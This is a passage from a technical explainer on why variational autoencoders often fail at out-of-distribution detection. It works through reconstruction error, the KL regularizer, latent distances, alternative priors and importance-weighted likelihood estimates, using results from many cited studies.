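Their explanation is that a VAE must reproduce every pixel in its place, so its likelihood depends on where things are as well as what they are. This suits portraits or road signs, which appear in roughly the same position every time. To test the idea, they shifted traffic signs by up to 10 pixels, turned faces upside down and rotated cars by 90 degrees. Each VAE consistently gave the altered images lower corrected likelihoods than the originals. Whether this is useful depends on the application, since an upside-down face may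 well be worth flagging but an off-center traffic sign usually is not.

### Why decoders rebuild foreign images well

Even with the pixel bias removed, using reconstruction error as a detector assumes that the network reconstructs out-of-distribution inputs poorly. Training lowers the error on the training data, but nothing in the objective raises it elsewhere. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) says the error should ideally rise wherever the density of the training data falls, but notes that an ordinary autoencoder can accurately reconstruct inputs from regions with no training data.

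*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that points arbitrarily far from all the training data can have zero reconstruction error. It starts with principal component analysis, which projects data onto a flat surface through its main directions of variation and then maps the result back. A point already on that surface comes back unchanged, so its error is zero, and the surface extends without limit. A fully trained linear autoencoder finds the same surface, so it has the same flaw. The linear VAE above does almost as badly. Its encoder pulls each latent slightly toward zero, so the decoder's output for a point on the axis is off by about 1% of the point's distance from the center.

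Nonlinear networks can have the same problem. Many use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. Bouman and Heskes argue that beyond the edge of the training data, often no more units switch on or off, so the network acts as a linear map from there outward. In their two-dimensional experiments, ReLU autoencoders reconstructed some areas well outside the data almost perfectly. Autoencoders with sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, mostly avoided this but could still reconstruct points between two clusters too well.

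They found the same on images. They trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7, searched that space for codes far from those of the training images, and decoded one. The image resembled none of the three digits, yet its reconstruction error was 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training image. Because they searched for this input, the result proves that an autoencoder can have blind spots, meaning anomalies it reconstructs well, but not that ordinary OOD images are often among them. The blind spots also depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and sometimes vanished from one pass over the training data to the next. A developer without examples of anomalies would struggle to tell whether a particular network has them.

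Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) warn in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, that with a flexible network and a large latent space, the encoder and decoder together can learn to copy any input exactly, whether or not it resembles the training data. The reconstruction error is then zero everywhere and cannot identify out-of-distribution inputs, even though training has met its objective. A small latent space prevents exact copying, but Bouman and Heskes's two-dimensional example shows that the network can still accurately reconstruct inputs unlike the training data.

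An experiment in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the limiting case. They trained autoencoders on clean photographs and tested whether reconstruction error could detect degraded ones. They measured reconstruction quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the error is smaller. A plain autoencoder reached 63.04 dB on clean images and 62.72 dB under the strongest blur, so it copied both almost perfectly. Its AUROC averaged 0.504 over 16 kinds and levels of degradation, which is about chance level.

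Their VAE failed in a different way, by reconstructing strongly blurred photographs better (37.01 dB) than clean ones (27.59 dB). Blurring reduced the mean squared error to about a ninth, because a VAE tends to lose fine detail and blurred photographs contain little of it. The average AUROC for blur was 0.133, so the detector usually ranked blurred images as more normal than clean ones. With the same model, the AUROC was 0.998 for added noise and 0.791 for rain, both of which add fine detail that the VAE cannot reproduce. The reconstruction error therefore measured mainly how much fine detail an image contained, and it detected only degradations that added fine detail.

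### Lesions and a change of scanner

Even a large reconstruction error does not show what is unusual about an input. In medical imaging, researchers train VAEs on scans of healthy people and treat poorly reconstructed areas as possible lesions. In *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Heer, Postels and colleagues (2021) tested this method on scans from a different source. They trained a VAE on brain scans from 653 healthy people and tested it on slices with and without a visible tumor, from a dataset recorded with other scanners and settings. They also added artificial lesions to healthy scans from the original source.

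The AUROCs for the mean absolute reconstruction error, the KL regularizer and the ELBO were as follows:

| Task | Reconstruction error | KL regularizer | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy slices from the new source vs. original source | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Tumor slices from the new source vs. original source | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Tumor slices vs. healthy slices from both sources | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
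| Artificial lesions vs. healthy slices, original source | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

The first row counts as successful OOD detection, since those slices do come from a different distribution. For a radiologist looking for tumors, however, it means that a change of scanner causes false alarms for healthy patients. The reconstruction error separated healthy slices of the two sources better than it separated tumor slices from healthy ones. Matching the brightness distribution of all scans to a common reference raised the AUROC for tumors only from 0.72 to 0.74.

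Heer and colleagues expected a lesion to produce a few large errors in a small area and a new scanner to produce small errors everywhere. They therefore tried the entropy of the error map, which measures how evenly the errors are spread. It reached an AUROC of only 0.65 for tumors. In a simpler test with handwritten digits and random noise as the OOD inputs, the reconstruction error detected both perfectly. The KL regularizer had an AUROC of 0 on both, so it was smaller for practically all of these images than for the brain scans the model was trained on.

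### The case for reconstruction scores

*Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability* (An and Cho, 2015) makes the best-known argument for scoring by the reconstruction term. The detector samples several latents from the encoder's distribution for an input, decodes each one into a mean and variance for every input variable, and computes the input's probability under the resulting distributions. The average over the latents is the reconstruction probability. The text defines it as an estimate of the reconstruction term, which averages log-probabilities, but the published algorithm averages the probabilities themselves. Neither version includes the KL regularizer.

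They give good reasons to prefer this score to a plain reconstruction error. The decoder's variance makes a deviation count less in variables that normally fluctuate and more in variables that normally do not. It also puts variables with different units on a common scale. A record of network traffic might contain a duration, a byte count and an error rate, and somebody would have to choose weights for a sum of squared errors over these.

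Thresholds on reconstruction probability are less objective than An and Cho claim. They argue that a probability of 1% means the same for any data, but for continuous variables the score is a density, which changes with the units. Measuring pixel brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides the density by 255 for every pixel. Even for discrete data, the score is a probability given a latent inferred from the input, so a threshold on it does not correspond to how rarely such inputs occur.

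In one MNIST experiment, each digit in turn served as the anomaly for a VAE trained on the other nine. The VAE's AUROC was above 0.9 for 0 and 2 and averaged 0.73 over all ten digits, compared with 0.69 for the reconstruction error of a plain autoencoder. The VAE did better on nine digits, though on one of them by only 0.001. On a network intrusion dataset, with training on normal traffic only, the VAE did clearly better on one of four types of attack (0.795 versus 0.727) and about the same on the rest. The two networks had different architectures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scoring method.

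Detection failed badly on the digit 1, with an AUROC of 0.136. The VAE was trained without any 1s but reconstructed them better than most of the digits it was trained on. An and Cho suggest that it had learned vertical strokes from other digits, such as 4, 7 and 9. Yamaç and colleagues found the same effect in a plain autoencoder trained on 4, 5 and 7, which reconstructed the digit 1 with a small error. A reconstruction score can detect an out-of-distribution input only if the input contains something that the decoder cannot build from features it learned in training.

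That condition seems to hold often enough in some current particle physics applications. CMS, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, cannot store every collision, so a hardware system called the trigger selects which ones to keep. One of its algorithms, AXOL1TL, uses a VAE trained on ordinary collisions to pick out unusual ones. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that the 2025 version switched from a score based on the encoder's mean output to the squared reconstruction error. For most of the simulated new-physics signals, it caught more events than the previous version at the same total selection rate. The update also added a new feature extractor, so the change of score may account for only part of the improvement.

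A second CMS anomaly detector, CICADA, was built around an autoencoder that reads energy deposits as a small image. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) explains that the network generalizes poorly by design, so that collisions unlike the training data get a higher reconstruction error. A reconstruction score depends on this poor generalization, which would be a defect in most applications.

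CMS also uses reconstruction error in the later analysis of stored data. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes a search for unknown heavy particles that decay into two jets (narrow sprays of particles). A VAE trained mostly on ordinary jets scores each jet by its reconstruction error, and the search keeps the 1% most anomalous collisions. Collisions with a high total mass are rare, and a single threshold would flag many of them just for being rare. The physicists therefore vary the threshold with mass, comparing each collision only with others of similar mass. In simulations, the method was more sensitive to both test signals than a search without any anomaly score, but less sensitive than a search designed for the specific signal.

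That adjustment removes some of what a likelihood would measure. A likelihood threshold is meant to flag rare inputs, whereas this search looks for jets with an unusual internal structure, and rarity in mass is a nuisance. Reconstruction error suits this purpose without approximating log p(x). Mistakes also do only moderate harm, because the anomaly search supplements other searches and a false alarm only adds to the background in the selected data.

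For images, the way the input is compared with its reconstruction can matter as much as the model. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built for a German railway company from a VAE that also classifies images. The detector compares features that a separate pretrained network extracts from the input and the reconstruction, rather than comparing their pixels, and combines the result with a score based on distances in the latent space. On image regions that software had picked out from a commuter train's camera recordings, it achieved an AUROC of 0.888 at separating people and trains from false detections that showed no real object. Scoring by mean squared error generally performed worse. The detector did less well on varied photo collections, and Orglmeister and colleagues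 attribute its success on the railway images to their uniformity, since the camera angle was the same and the weather and lighting changed little.

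## What the KL regularizer adds

Subtracting the KL regularizer ranked the linear VAE's two inputs correctly, but it rarely corrects the ranking on images. Encoders tend to map out-of-distribution images to latents with ordinary density under the prior, and differences in the reconstruction term are usually much larger than differences in the KL term.

### Distance and precision

The amount that each latent coordinate adds to the KL regularizer splits into two parts:

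> ½μ² + ½(σ² − 1 − log σ²)

The first part grows with the distance between the encoder's mean and the center of the prior. It is 2 nats for a mean of 2 and 32 nats for a mean of 8. The second part is zero at σ = 1 and grows slowly as the encoder's distribution over the coordinate narrows, reaching 1.8 nats at σ = 0.1 and 4.1 nats at σ = 0.01. Each further tenfold reduction in σ adds about 2.3 nats.

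In the linear VAE, the encoder outputs a σ of about 0.1 for both A and B, so precision adds 1.8 nats to each. Distance adds 0.1 nats for A and 31.4 for B, so the difference between their totals of 1.9 and 33.2 nats comes entirely from distance.

That encoder maps distant inputs to distant latents without limit, whereas a trained neural network may map a distant input anywhere.

### Foreign images inside the prior

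Training lowers the KL regularizer only on the training images, which pulls their latents toward the prior. The encoder applies the same function to every other image, and Csiszárik, Benkő and Varga (2019) argue in *Negative Sampling in Variational Autoencoders* that it will naturally map OOD inputs close to the prior as well.

The prior also covers regions that the training images do not use. The aggregated posterior q(z) describes where the training images' latents lie. Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed (2018), in *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference*, relate it to the KL regularizer with a formula from earlier work by Hoffman and Johnson:

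> average KL regularizer = KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ) + I(x; z)

The last term is the mutual information, which measures how much information a latent contains about the image it came from. Over a training set, it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of images, which is 10.8 nats for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The other term is the mismatch between the aggregated posterior and the prior.

For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, Rosca and colleagues estimated a mismatch of 44.7 nats with Bernoulli pixels and 256.7 nats with a quantized normal distribution, a Gaussian adapted to discrete pixel values. In the second model, the mismatch must account for at least 96% of the average KL regularizer. That model also reconstructed images better, which required its latents to carry more information about each image. The mismatch did not shrink when the encoder used a more flexible distribution than a Gaussian.

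*Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes "holes" in the latent space, regions with high density under the prior but very low density under the aggregated posterior. If the encoder maps an out-of-distribution image into a hole, the KL regularizer is small even though no training image has a latent nearby. In *Resultant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) report this kind of overlap between the prior and the latents of out-of-distribution images, and replace the prior in the score with a distribution fitted to the training latents.

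Rosca and colleagues tested the ELBO on images from holes in a VAE's latent space. They drew latents from the prior, kept those with low density under the aggregated posterior, and decoded them. The images looked unlike the data, with thickened strokes for colored digits and strong white backgrounds for CelebA and CIFAR-10. The ELBO was lower than for real data on the digits, as a detector requires, but higher on CelebA and CIFAR-10.

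A developer can shrink the holes by multiplying the KL regularizer by a weight β above 1 during training, which gives a model called a β-VAE. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025) reports that at a very high weight the aggregated posterior approximately matches the prior. This does not seem to help detection. When Xiao and colleagues trained β-VAEs on CIFAR-10, the weight made as little difference to the AUROC of the likelihood for LSUN and CelebA as for SVHN:

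| KL weight β | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, LSUN | AUROC, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.189 | 0.474 | 0.499 |
| 0.5 | 0.171 | 0.465 | 0.477 |
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.494 | 0.465 |
| 5 | 0.194 | 0.469 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.153 | 0.442 | 0.462 |

The value for SVHN was lowest at β = 10. The AUROC for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST stayed between 0.15 and 0.23. Matching the prior more closely does not train the encoder to map out-of-distribution images elsewhere.

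### Latents that carry no information

In many VAEs, some latent coordinates stop depending on the input, which is called posterior collapse. The encoder outputs a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1 in these coordinates for every training image, and the decoder ignores them. A collapsed coordinate therefore adds almost nothing to the KL regularizer for a training image, or for a foreign image unless that image reactivates it. When Rosca and colleagues trained a VAE with 1,000 latent coordinates on colored digits, it used only a few, and the KL was close to zero in most of the rest.

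Adding coordinates is therefore not a way to make the regularizer more sensitive. Csiszárik and colleagues trained VAEs with Bernoulli pixels on Fashion-MNIST and measured the average KL regularizer on new clothing images and on MNIST digits:

| Latent coordinates | KL, Fashion-MNIST (nats) | KL, MNIST (nats) | AUROC of the KL alone | AUROC of the ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.6 | 31.9 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
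| 50 | 16.1 | 19.4 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 16.1 | 18.7 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 250 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 500 | 17.7 | 18.8 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

The KL for clothing rose by only 2 nats with fifty times as many coordinates. The figure of 31.9 for digits is unstable, with a standard deviation of 16.9 over five runs.

Preventing posterior collapse can create holes. *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) found no holes in ordinary VAEs trained on text, but found them after applying existing remedies for collapse. This makes sense because if every coordinate collapses, the aggregated posterior equals the prior exactly, so there are no holes, but the latents also contain no information about the input.

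### A few nats against a thousand

Even when the KL regularizer is larger for foreign images, the difference is usually too small to change the order of the ELBOs. In the table above, the KL for the model with 50 coordinates was 3.3 nats higher on digits than on clothing. But its ELBO was better on digits by 0.07 bits per pixel, or about 38 nats per image, so the reconstruction term must have been about 41 nats better on digits.

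The gap is much wider for color photographs. Xiao and colleagues' VAE scored SVHN 0.49 BPD better than CIFAR-10, which is about 1,040 nats per image. Their likelihood estimate already includes the prior, so the latent penalty for SVHN would have to rise by another 1,040 nats to make the averages equal. Spread over the model's 100 latent coordinates, that is 10.4 nats each. A latent at the center of the prior would have to move about 4.6 standard deviations in every coordinate to add that much. By comparison, the whole KL regularizer in Rosca and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 figure, mismatch plus mutual information, averages at most 268 nats per training image.

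The KL regularizer also matters little when the ELBO succeeds. In *Density-Informed VAE (DiVAE)*, Alessi, Ansuini and Rodríguez (2025) trained VAEs on MNIST digits and tested them on Fashion-MNIST clothing images. With an ordinary VAE, the average ELBO was 1,059 nats lower for clothing than for digits, while the KL regularizer was only 3.2 nats higher. The average log-density of the latents under the prior was half a nat higher for clothing, whereas a detector needs it to be lower.

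Some VAEs have a much larger KL regularizer. *D2C* (2021) quotes about 2,810 nats for NVAE, a VAE with many layers of latents. But a large regularizer helps detect foreign images only if they increase it, and a simple foreign image may need less information in its latents than a detailed photograph. Rosca and colleagues found higher KL values for more complex datasets when they kept the number of latents fixed.

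### Bernoulli pixels and Gaussian pixels

Csiszárik and colleagues separated the effects of the two ELBO terms by training the same architectures with different observation models. The grayscale models had 10 latent coordinates and the color models had 100. For each VAE, they computed one AUROC from the ELBO and another from the KL regularizer alone, and averaged each over five runs. "Letters" is EMNIST-Letters, a set of handwritten letters in MNIST format.

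| Trained on | OOD images | ELBO, Bernoulli | ELBO, Gaussian | KL alone, Bernoulli | KL alone, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Letters | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| MNIST | Letters | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Letters | Fashion-MNIST | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
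| Letters | MNIST | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

On the best-known grayscale pair, Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, changing the pixel likelihood from Bernoulli to Gaussian raised the ELBO's AUROC from 0.46 to 0.98 and removed the reversal that Nalisnick and colleagues had reported. A likely reason is that a Gaussian with a single variance for all pixels does not favor black pixels over gray ones, so digits no longer score higher because of their black background.

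Under the Gaussian model, the KL regularizer's own AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.26, so most digits had a smaller KL than most clothing images. The ELBO still ranked the images correctly because the reconstruction term outweighed the regularizer's incorrect ranking.

Gaussian pixels do not improve detection for every pair of datasets. For MNIST against letters, they lowered the ELBO's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.14 between runs. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, they lowered it from 0.59 to 0.25, and a quantized Gaussian gave 0.19. A developer would need out-of-distribution examples to choose the observation model.

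The two color rows also suggest that the KL regularizer depends more on the image than on the training set. If a score ignores the training data, its AUROCs for the two directions should add up to 1. The AUROCs of the KL alone add up to 0.99 with Gaussian pixels and 1.16 with Bernoulli pixels. The Bernoulli sum is about the same as for the likelihoods of Xiao and colleagues' VAE.

### Teaching the encoder with negative examples

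Csiszárik and colleagues' remedy is to train the encoder to send foreign images away from the prior. They add a second set of images, the negative samples, and a second prior for them, a Gaussian with the same shape but a shifted mean. The loss to minimize becomes

> −ELBO(x) + KL( q(z|x̄) ‖ p̄(z) )

where x̄ is a negative sample and p̄ is the shifted prior. They shifted the mean to 8 in each of the 10 coordinates for grayscale images and to 25 in each of the 100 for color images. By the KL formula, an image whose latent matches the shifted prior has a KL regularizer of 320 nats in the first case and 31,250 in the second. These values are large enough to outweigh the pixel terms. In a variant of the Fashion-MNIST experiment, the measured KL for MNIST was between about 320 and 340 nats, compared with about 16 for clothing.

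With letters as the negatives, the AUROC for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST rose to 1.00 under both observation models. With downsized ImageNet photographs as the negatives, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose to between 0.90 and 0.93. In the color experiments, the ELBO and the KL alone had the same AUROC, which suggests that the KL now determined the ranking.

The method depends heavily on the choice of negatives. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the AUROC was 0.47 with random noise as the negatives and 0.44 with noisy copies of the clothing images. Neither is much better than the original 0.46. Csiszárik and colleagues think that noise is too easy for the encoder to recognize. Using clothing images as negatives also did not help a model trained on letters to detect digits (0.58 before and after). Csiszárik and colleagues suggest that useful negatives have to lie between the training images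 and the OOD images, which a developer cannot check without knowing what the OOD images will be. They also chose the size of the shift by testing it on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so the results on those pairs are somewhat optimistic.

Another version uses the VAE's own generated images as negatives, so it needs no second dataset. The decoder, meanwhile, learns to produce images that the encoder maps back to the ordinary prior. This raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN to between 0.81 and 0.84. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, it raised the AUROC from 0.46 to 0.70 with Bernoulli pixels but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.80 with Gaussian ones. The Bernoulli model also became worse at modeling new clothing images, and its BPD on them rose from 0.44 to 0.68.

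### Distance from the training latents

A detector can keep the ordinary VAE and compare a latent with the training latents instead of the prior. The latent Mahalanobis distance does this with

> D(z)² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

where m is the mean of the training latents and S is their covariance matrix. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count more in directions where the training latents vary little. If they have a standard deviation of 0.1 in some direction, a latent one unit from their mean adds 100 to D², but the same unit of distance from the center of the prior adds only half a nat to the KL regularizer.

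Xiao and colleagues tested this distance as one of their baselines. On the VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, it reached an AUROC of 0.877 for MNIST, up from 0.201 for the likelihood, and at least 0.95 for every other OOD set. On the VAE trained on CIFAR-10, it mostly failed:

| OOD images | Likelihood | Latent Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.008 | 0.027 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.074 | 0.183 |
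| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.279 |
| LSUN | 0.494 | 0.527 |
| CelebA | 0.465 | 0.576 |
| Constant | 0.258 | 0.431 |
| Noise | 1 | 0.983 |

An AUROC of 0.027 means that the latents of digits are nearly always closer to the mean of the CIFAR-10 latents than the latents of CIFAR-10 images are.

*VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* (Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) explains that samples from a standard Gaussian in n dimensions lie in a thin shell about √n from the center, or about 10 when n is 100, although the density is highest at the center. An out-of-distribution image with a latent at the center would therefore be far from nearly every sample, yet both the KL regularizer and the Mahalanobis distance would rate it as more normal than the samples in the shell.

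Ascarate and colleagues measure the average distance from a latent to the three nearest training latents, which would be large for a latent in an empty center. They also train the model with each latent described by a radius and a set of angles. They replace the usual KL regularizer with penalties that gather the training latents in a small region of the sphere, so the training objective is no longer an ELBO. They report that their method detected unusual landscapes in Mars rover images and odd-looking galaxies better than existing methods.

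Latent distances can help where reconstruction error does poorly. Rouzoumka, Terreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-Space Metrics for Complex-Valued VAE Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Radar Clutter*, trained VAEs on radar clutter (unwanted echoes, for example from the sea) and treated targets as OOD inputs, with every threshold set to give a 1% false alarm rate. Reconstruction error detected targets best on synthetic data, and on real sea data it was slightly better on average for moving targets. For echoes with no measured motion toward or away from the radar, its performance dropped sharply, while that of the Mahalanobis distance dropped less. A classical radar detector that uses no neural network did best on these echoes.

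Their KL score performed poorly in every setting, but it measures divergence from a Gaussian fitted to the clutter latents, whereas the ELBO's KL regularizer measures divergence from the prior. The covariance of that Gaussian is the average of the encoder's variances and omits the spread of the means between inputs, which may partly explain the poor performance. The reconstruction detector also used 12 latent coordinates while the latent scores used 32, so the comparison varies the number of coordinates as well as the score.

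### Changing the prior

Another approach gives the VAE a prior that fits the training latents better. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains* (Jacob and Diao, 2025) does this for monitoring computer systems. Its detector scores a latent by its density under a standard Gaussian prior, a mixture of Gaussians learned during training, or a distribution fitted to the latents afterward. The two main variants reached peak F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.79 and 0.76, compared with 0.66 for the best existing method. However, the VAE also separates features that change with operating conditions from features that do not, so the prior may account for only part of the improvement.

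DiVAE adds a training penalty to a VAE with a chosen prior. The penalty aligns the prior's log-density at each latent with an estimate of the training data's density around the corresponding image, which Alessi and colleagues compute after reducing the data to the latent space's dimension. In the Fashion-MNIST test, an ordinary VAE with a learned mixture prior gave clothing latents a log-density 2.8 nats lower than digit latents, and the penalty widened this difference to 3.6 nats. With another learned prior, the VampPrior, the penalty narrowed the difference from 3.1 to 2.8 nats. Across all nine combinations of prior and training method, the KL regularizer was between 1 and 10 nats higher for clothing, while the ELBO was about 1,000 to 1,240 nats lower. Alessi and colleagues used small datasets and did not report AUROCs.

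Floto, Kremer and Nica (2023), in *The Tilted Variational Autoencoder*, address the empty center directly. They multiply the Gaussian density by exp(τ‖z‖), where ‖z‖ is the distance from the center, so that the density peaks on a sphere of radius τ. The encoder's standard deviation stays at 1, and the KL regularizer becomes approximately

> ½(‖μ‖ − μ*)² + constant

where μ* is the best distance for the encoder's mean. A latent near the center now incurs a penalty. In a model trained on Fashion-MNIST with 10 coordinates, 99.9% of the latents fell where the prior's density was at least a quarter of its maximum, compared with 21.3% for a standard Gaussian prior.

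| Trained on | OOD images | Standard prior | Tilted prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.375 | 0.999 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Constant | 0.975 | 0.798 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.0 | 0.797 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.676 | 0.877 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.209 | 0.143 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant | 0.015 | 0.0 |

The tilted VAE's gain on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST may not come only from its prior. Floto and colleagues scored the tilted VAE with Gaussian pixels but say they used a categorical loss for the comparison models. If those include the VAE with the standard prior, the different observation model could explain much of the improvement, since Csiszárik and colleagues reached 0.98 on this pair with Gaussian pixels and a standard prior. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the tilted prior made the reversal worse.

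For these harder cases, Floto and colleagues propose the Will-It-Move test. It fine-tunes the VAE on the unlabeled images being checked, pulling their latents toward a different prior while holding the latents of the training images in place. The latents of out-of-distribution images should move more than those of images similar to the training data. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose to 0.991.

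The test requires more information than an ordinary detector has. In the experiments, half of the unlabeled images in each batch were OOD. Fine-tuning also reduced the speed from about 97 images per second to one every two seconds. A version with two ordinary Gaussian priors still reached 0.940 on SVHN, so most of the improvement came from training on a batch that contained OOD images, and much less from the tilted prior.

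## What more posterior samples can and cannot fix

A detector can compute its score more carefully without changing the VAE's prior or retraining its encoder. The usual ELBO estimate is noisy, and the ELBO itself lies below log p(x), so poor estimation could cause some of the reversals. Drawing more latents from q(z|x) for each input gives either a more precise estimate of the ELBO or an estimate of log p(x), depending on how the detector combines the samples.

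### Averaging before or after the logarithm

For each latent drawn from the approximate posterior, let w be the ratio

> w(z) = p(x|z) p(z) / q(z|x)

The ELBO is the average of log w(z) over latents z drawn from the encoder's approximate posterior q(z|x), where w(z) = p(x, z) / q(z|x). Averaging log w(z) over 1,000 samples instead of one cuts the standard deviation of the estimate by a factor of about 32. As the number of samples grows, the estimate converges to the ELBO, which still differs from log p(x) by the inference gap. Computing the KL term in closed form and sampling only the reconstruction term gives the same limit.

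The average of w itself has a different limit, because q cancels:

> E_q{ w(z) } = ∫ q(z|x) · p(x|z) p(z) / q(z|x) dz = p(x)

Averaging the ratios first and then taking the logarithm therefore approaches log p(x).

Suppose two latents have log ratios of −100 and −110. Averaging the log ratios gives −105. Averaging the ratios first gives

> log{ (e⁻¹⁰⁰ + e⁻¹¹⁰) / 2 } ≈ −100.7

The second ratio is about 22,000 times smaller than the first, so it hardly affects the sum. Including the second ratio lowers the log of the average ratio by only 0.7 nats, because the sum is divided by two, but it lowers the average of the log ratios by five nats.

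Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, use the second method to define a bound for any number of samples k:

> L_k(x) = E{ log[ (w(z₁) + … + w(z_k)) / k ] }

With k = 1, the k-sample importance-weighted bound is the ELBO. "Importance Weighted Autoencoders" proves that the bound never gets looser as k grows, and that it converges to log p(x) if the ratio w = p(x, z)/q(z|x) is bounded. If each latent drawn from the encoder were equally likely to have log w = −100 or log w = −110, the bound would be −105 for one sample, about −102.8 for two and −100.8 for ten, while log p(x) would be about −100.7.

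Burda and colleagues introduced the importance-weighted bound mainly as a training objective. They argue that the ELBO is too strict because it heavily penalizes an encoder that places only 20% of its samples where the true posterior is high, even though such an encoder may be good enough. Training with the new bound produces a different model, whereas a detector that uses it only at test time changes the likelihood estimate but not the model.

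The algorithm for one input is short:

1. Run the encoder once to get the mean and standard deviation of q(z|x).
2. Draw k latents from that distribution.
3. Run the decoder on each latent and compute log p(x|z) at the actual input.
4. Add log p(z) and subtract log q(z|x) to get each log ratio.
5. Subtract the largest log ratio from all of them, exponentiate, average, take the logarithm, and add the largest log ratio back.

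The subtraction in the last step is necessary because the ratios for a color photograph can be around e⁻⁸⁸⁰⁰, which a computer would round to zero. The result depends heavily on the best sample, because the estimate is never above the largest log ratio and never more than log k below it (4.6 nats for 100 samples).

The average ratio can easily be far too low if the samples miss the latents that explain the image, but it is rarely far too high. Because its expected value is p(x), the probability that it exceeds p(x) by a factor of 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000.

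Domke and Sheldon show in *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* that, for large k, the remaining shortfall is approximately the variance of w divided by 2k·p(x)². In the example with two equally common log ratios, this comes to 1/(2k) nats, so 100 samples are more than enough. If w varies greatly, the formula applies only at impractically large sample counts.

### Where the inference gap comes from

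How many samples a detector needs depends on how well the encoder's distribution matches the true posterior. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the inference gap into two parts. The approximation gap arises because the encoder can output only a restricted family of distributions, usually Gaussians with independent coordinates. A posterior with two peaks, or with correlated coordinates, does not fit that family. The amortization gap arises because one network has to serve every input, so it may not find the best Gaussian for a particular image. With q* for that best Gaussian,

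> inference gap = { log p(x) − ELBO with q* } + { ELBO with q* − ELBO with q }

To measure the parts, they optimized a separate mean and variance for each image while keeping the decoder fixed. They did this for 1,000 training images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and for 100 from CIFAR-10. All pixel values were first rounded to 0 or 1. The averages, in nats per image, were:

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Binarized CIFAR-10 |
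|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated log p(x) | −89.80 | −97.47 | −816.9 |
| ELBO, best Gaussian for each image | −91.23 | −100.53 | −831.65 |
| ELBO, encoder's Gaussian | −92.57 | −104.75 | −869.12 |
| Approximation gap | 1.43 | 3.06 | 14.75 |
| Amortization gap | 1.34 | 4.22 | 37.47 |

On the more complex images, most of the gap came from the shared encoder. A larger encoder reduced this part, the amortization gap, from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on Fashion-MNIST. In another experiment, Cremer and colleagues kept a trained MNIST decoder and replaced its encoder with a network without hidden layers. The ELBO fell to −129.8, while log p(x) stayed at −84.7. Amortization accounted for 43 of the 45 nats between them. So the ELBO can change a lot while the model's probability for each image stays the same.

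The approximation gap is small partly because the decoder adapts to the encoder during training. In the MNIST model trained with a Gaussian encoder, the bound computed with the best Gaussian for each image was only 1.4 nats below log p(x), compared with 24.6 nats in a model trained with a more flexible approximate posterior. Training a VAE with Gaussians thus makes the true posteriors of the training images more Gaussian, but nothing in training encourages this for out-of-distribution images.

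The encoder may be less accurate on new images than on its training images. On held-out Fashion-MNIST images, Cremer and colleagues found about the same approximation gap as on the training images, but the encoder overfitted more than the decoder. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an overly expressive encoder makes the whole VAE generalize worse, and that the encoder's flexibility should be limited. Both results concern images from the training distribution, so they make a larger gap on OOD images plausible but don't measure it.

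### A misplaced posterior

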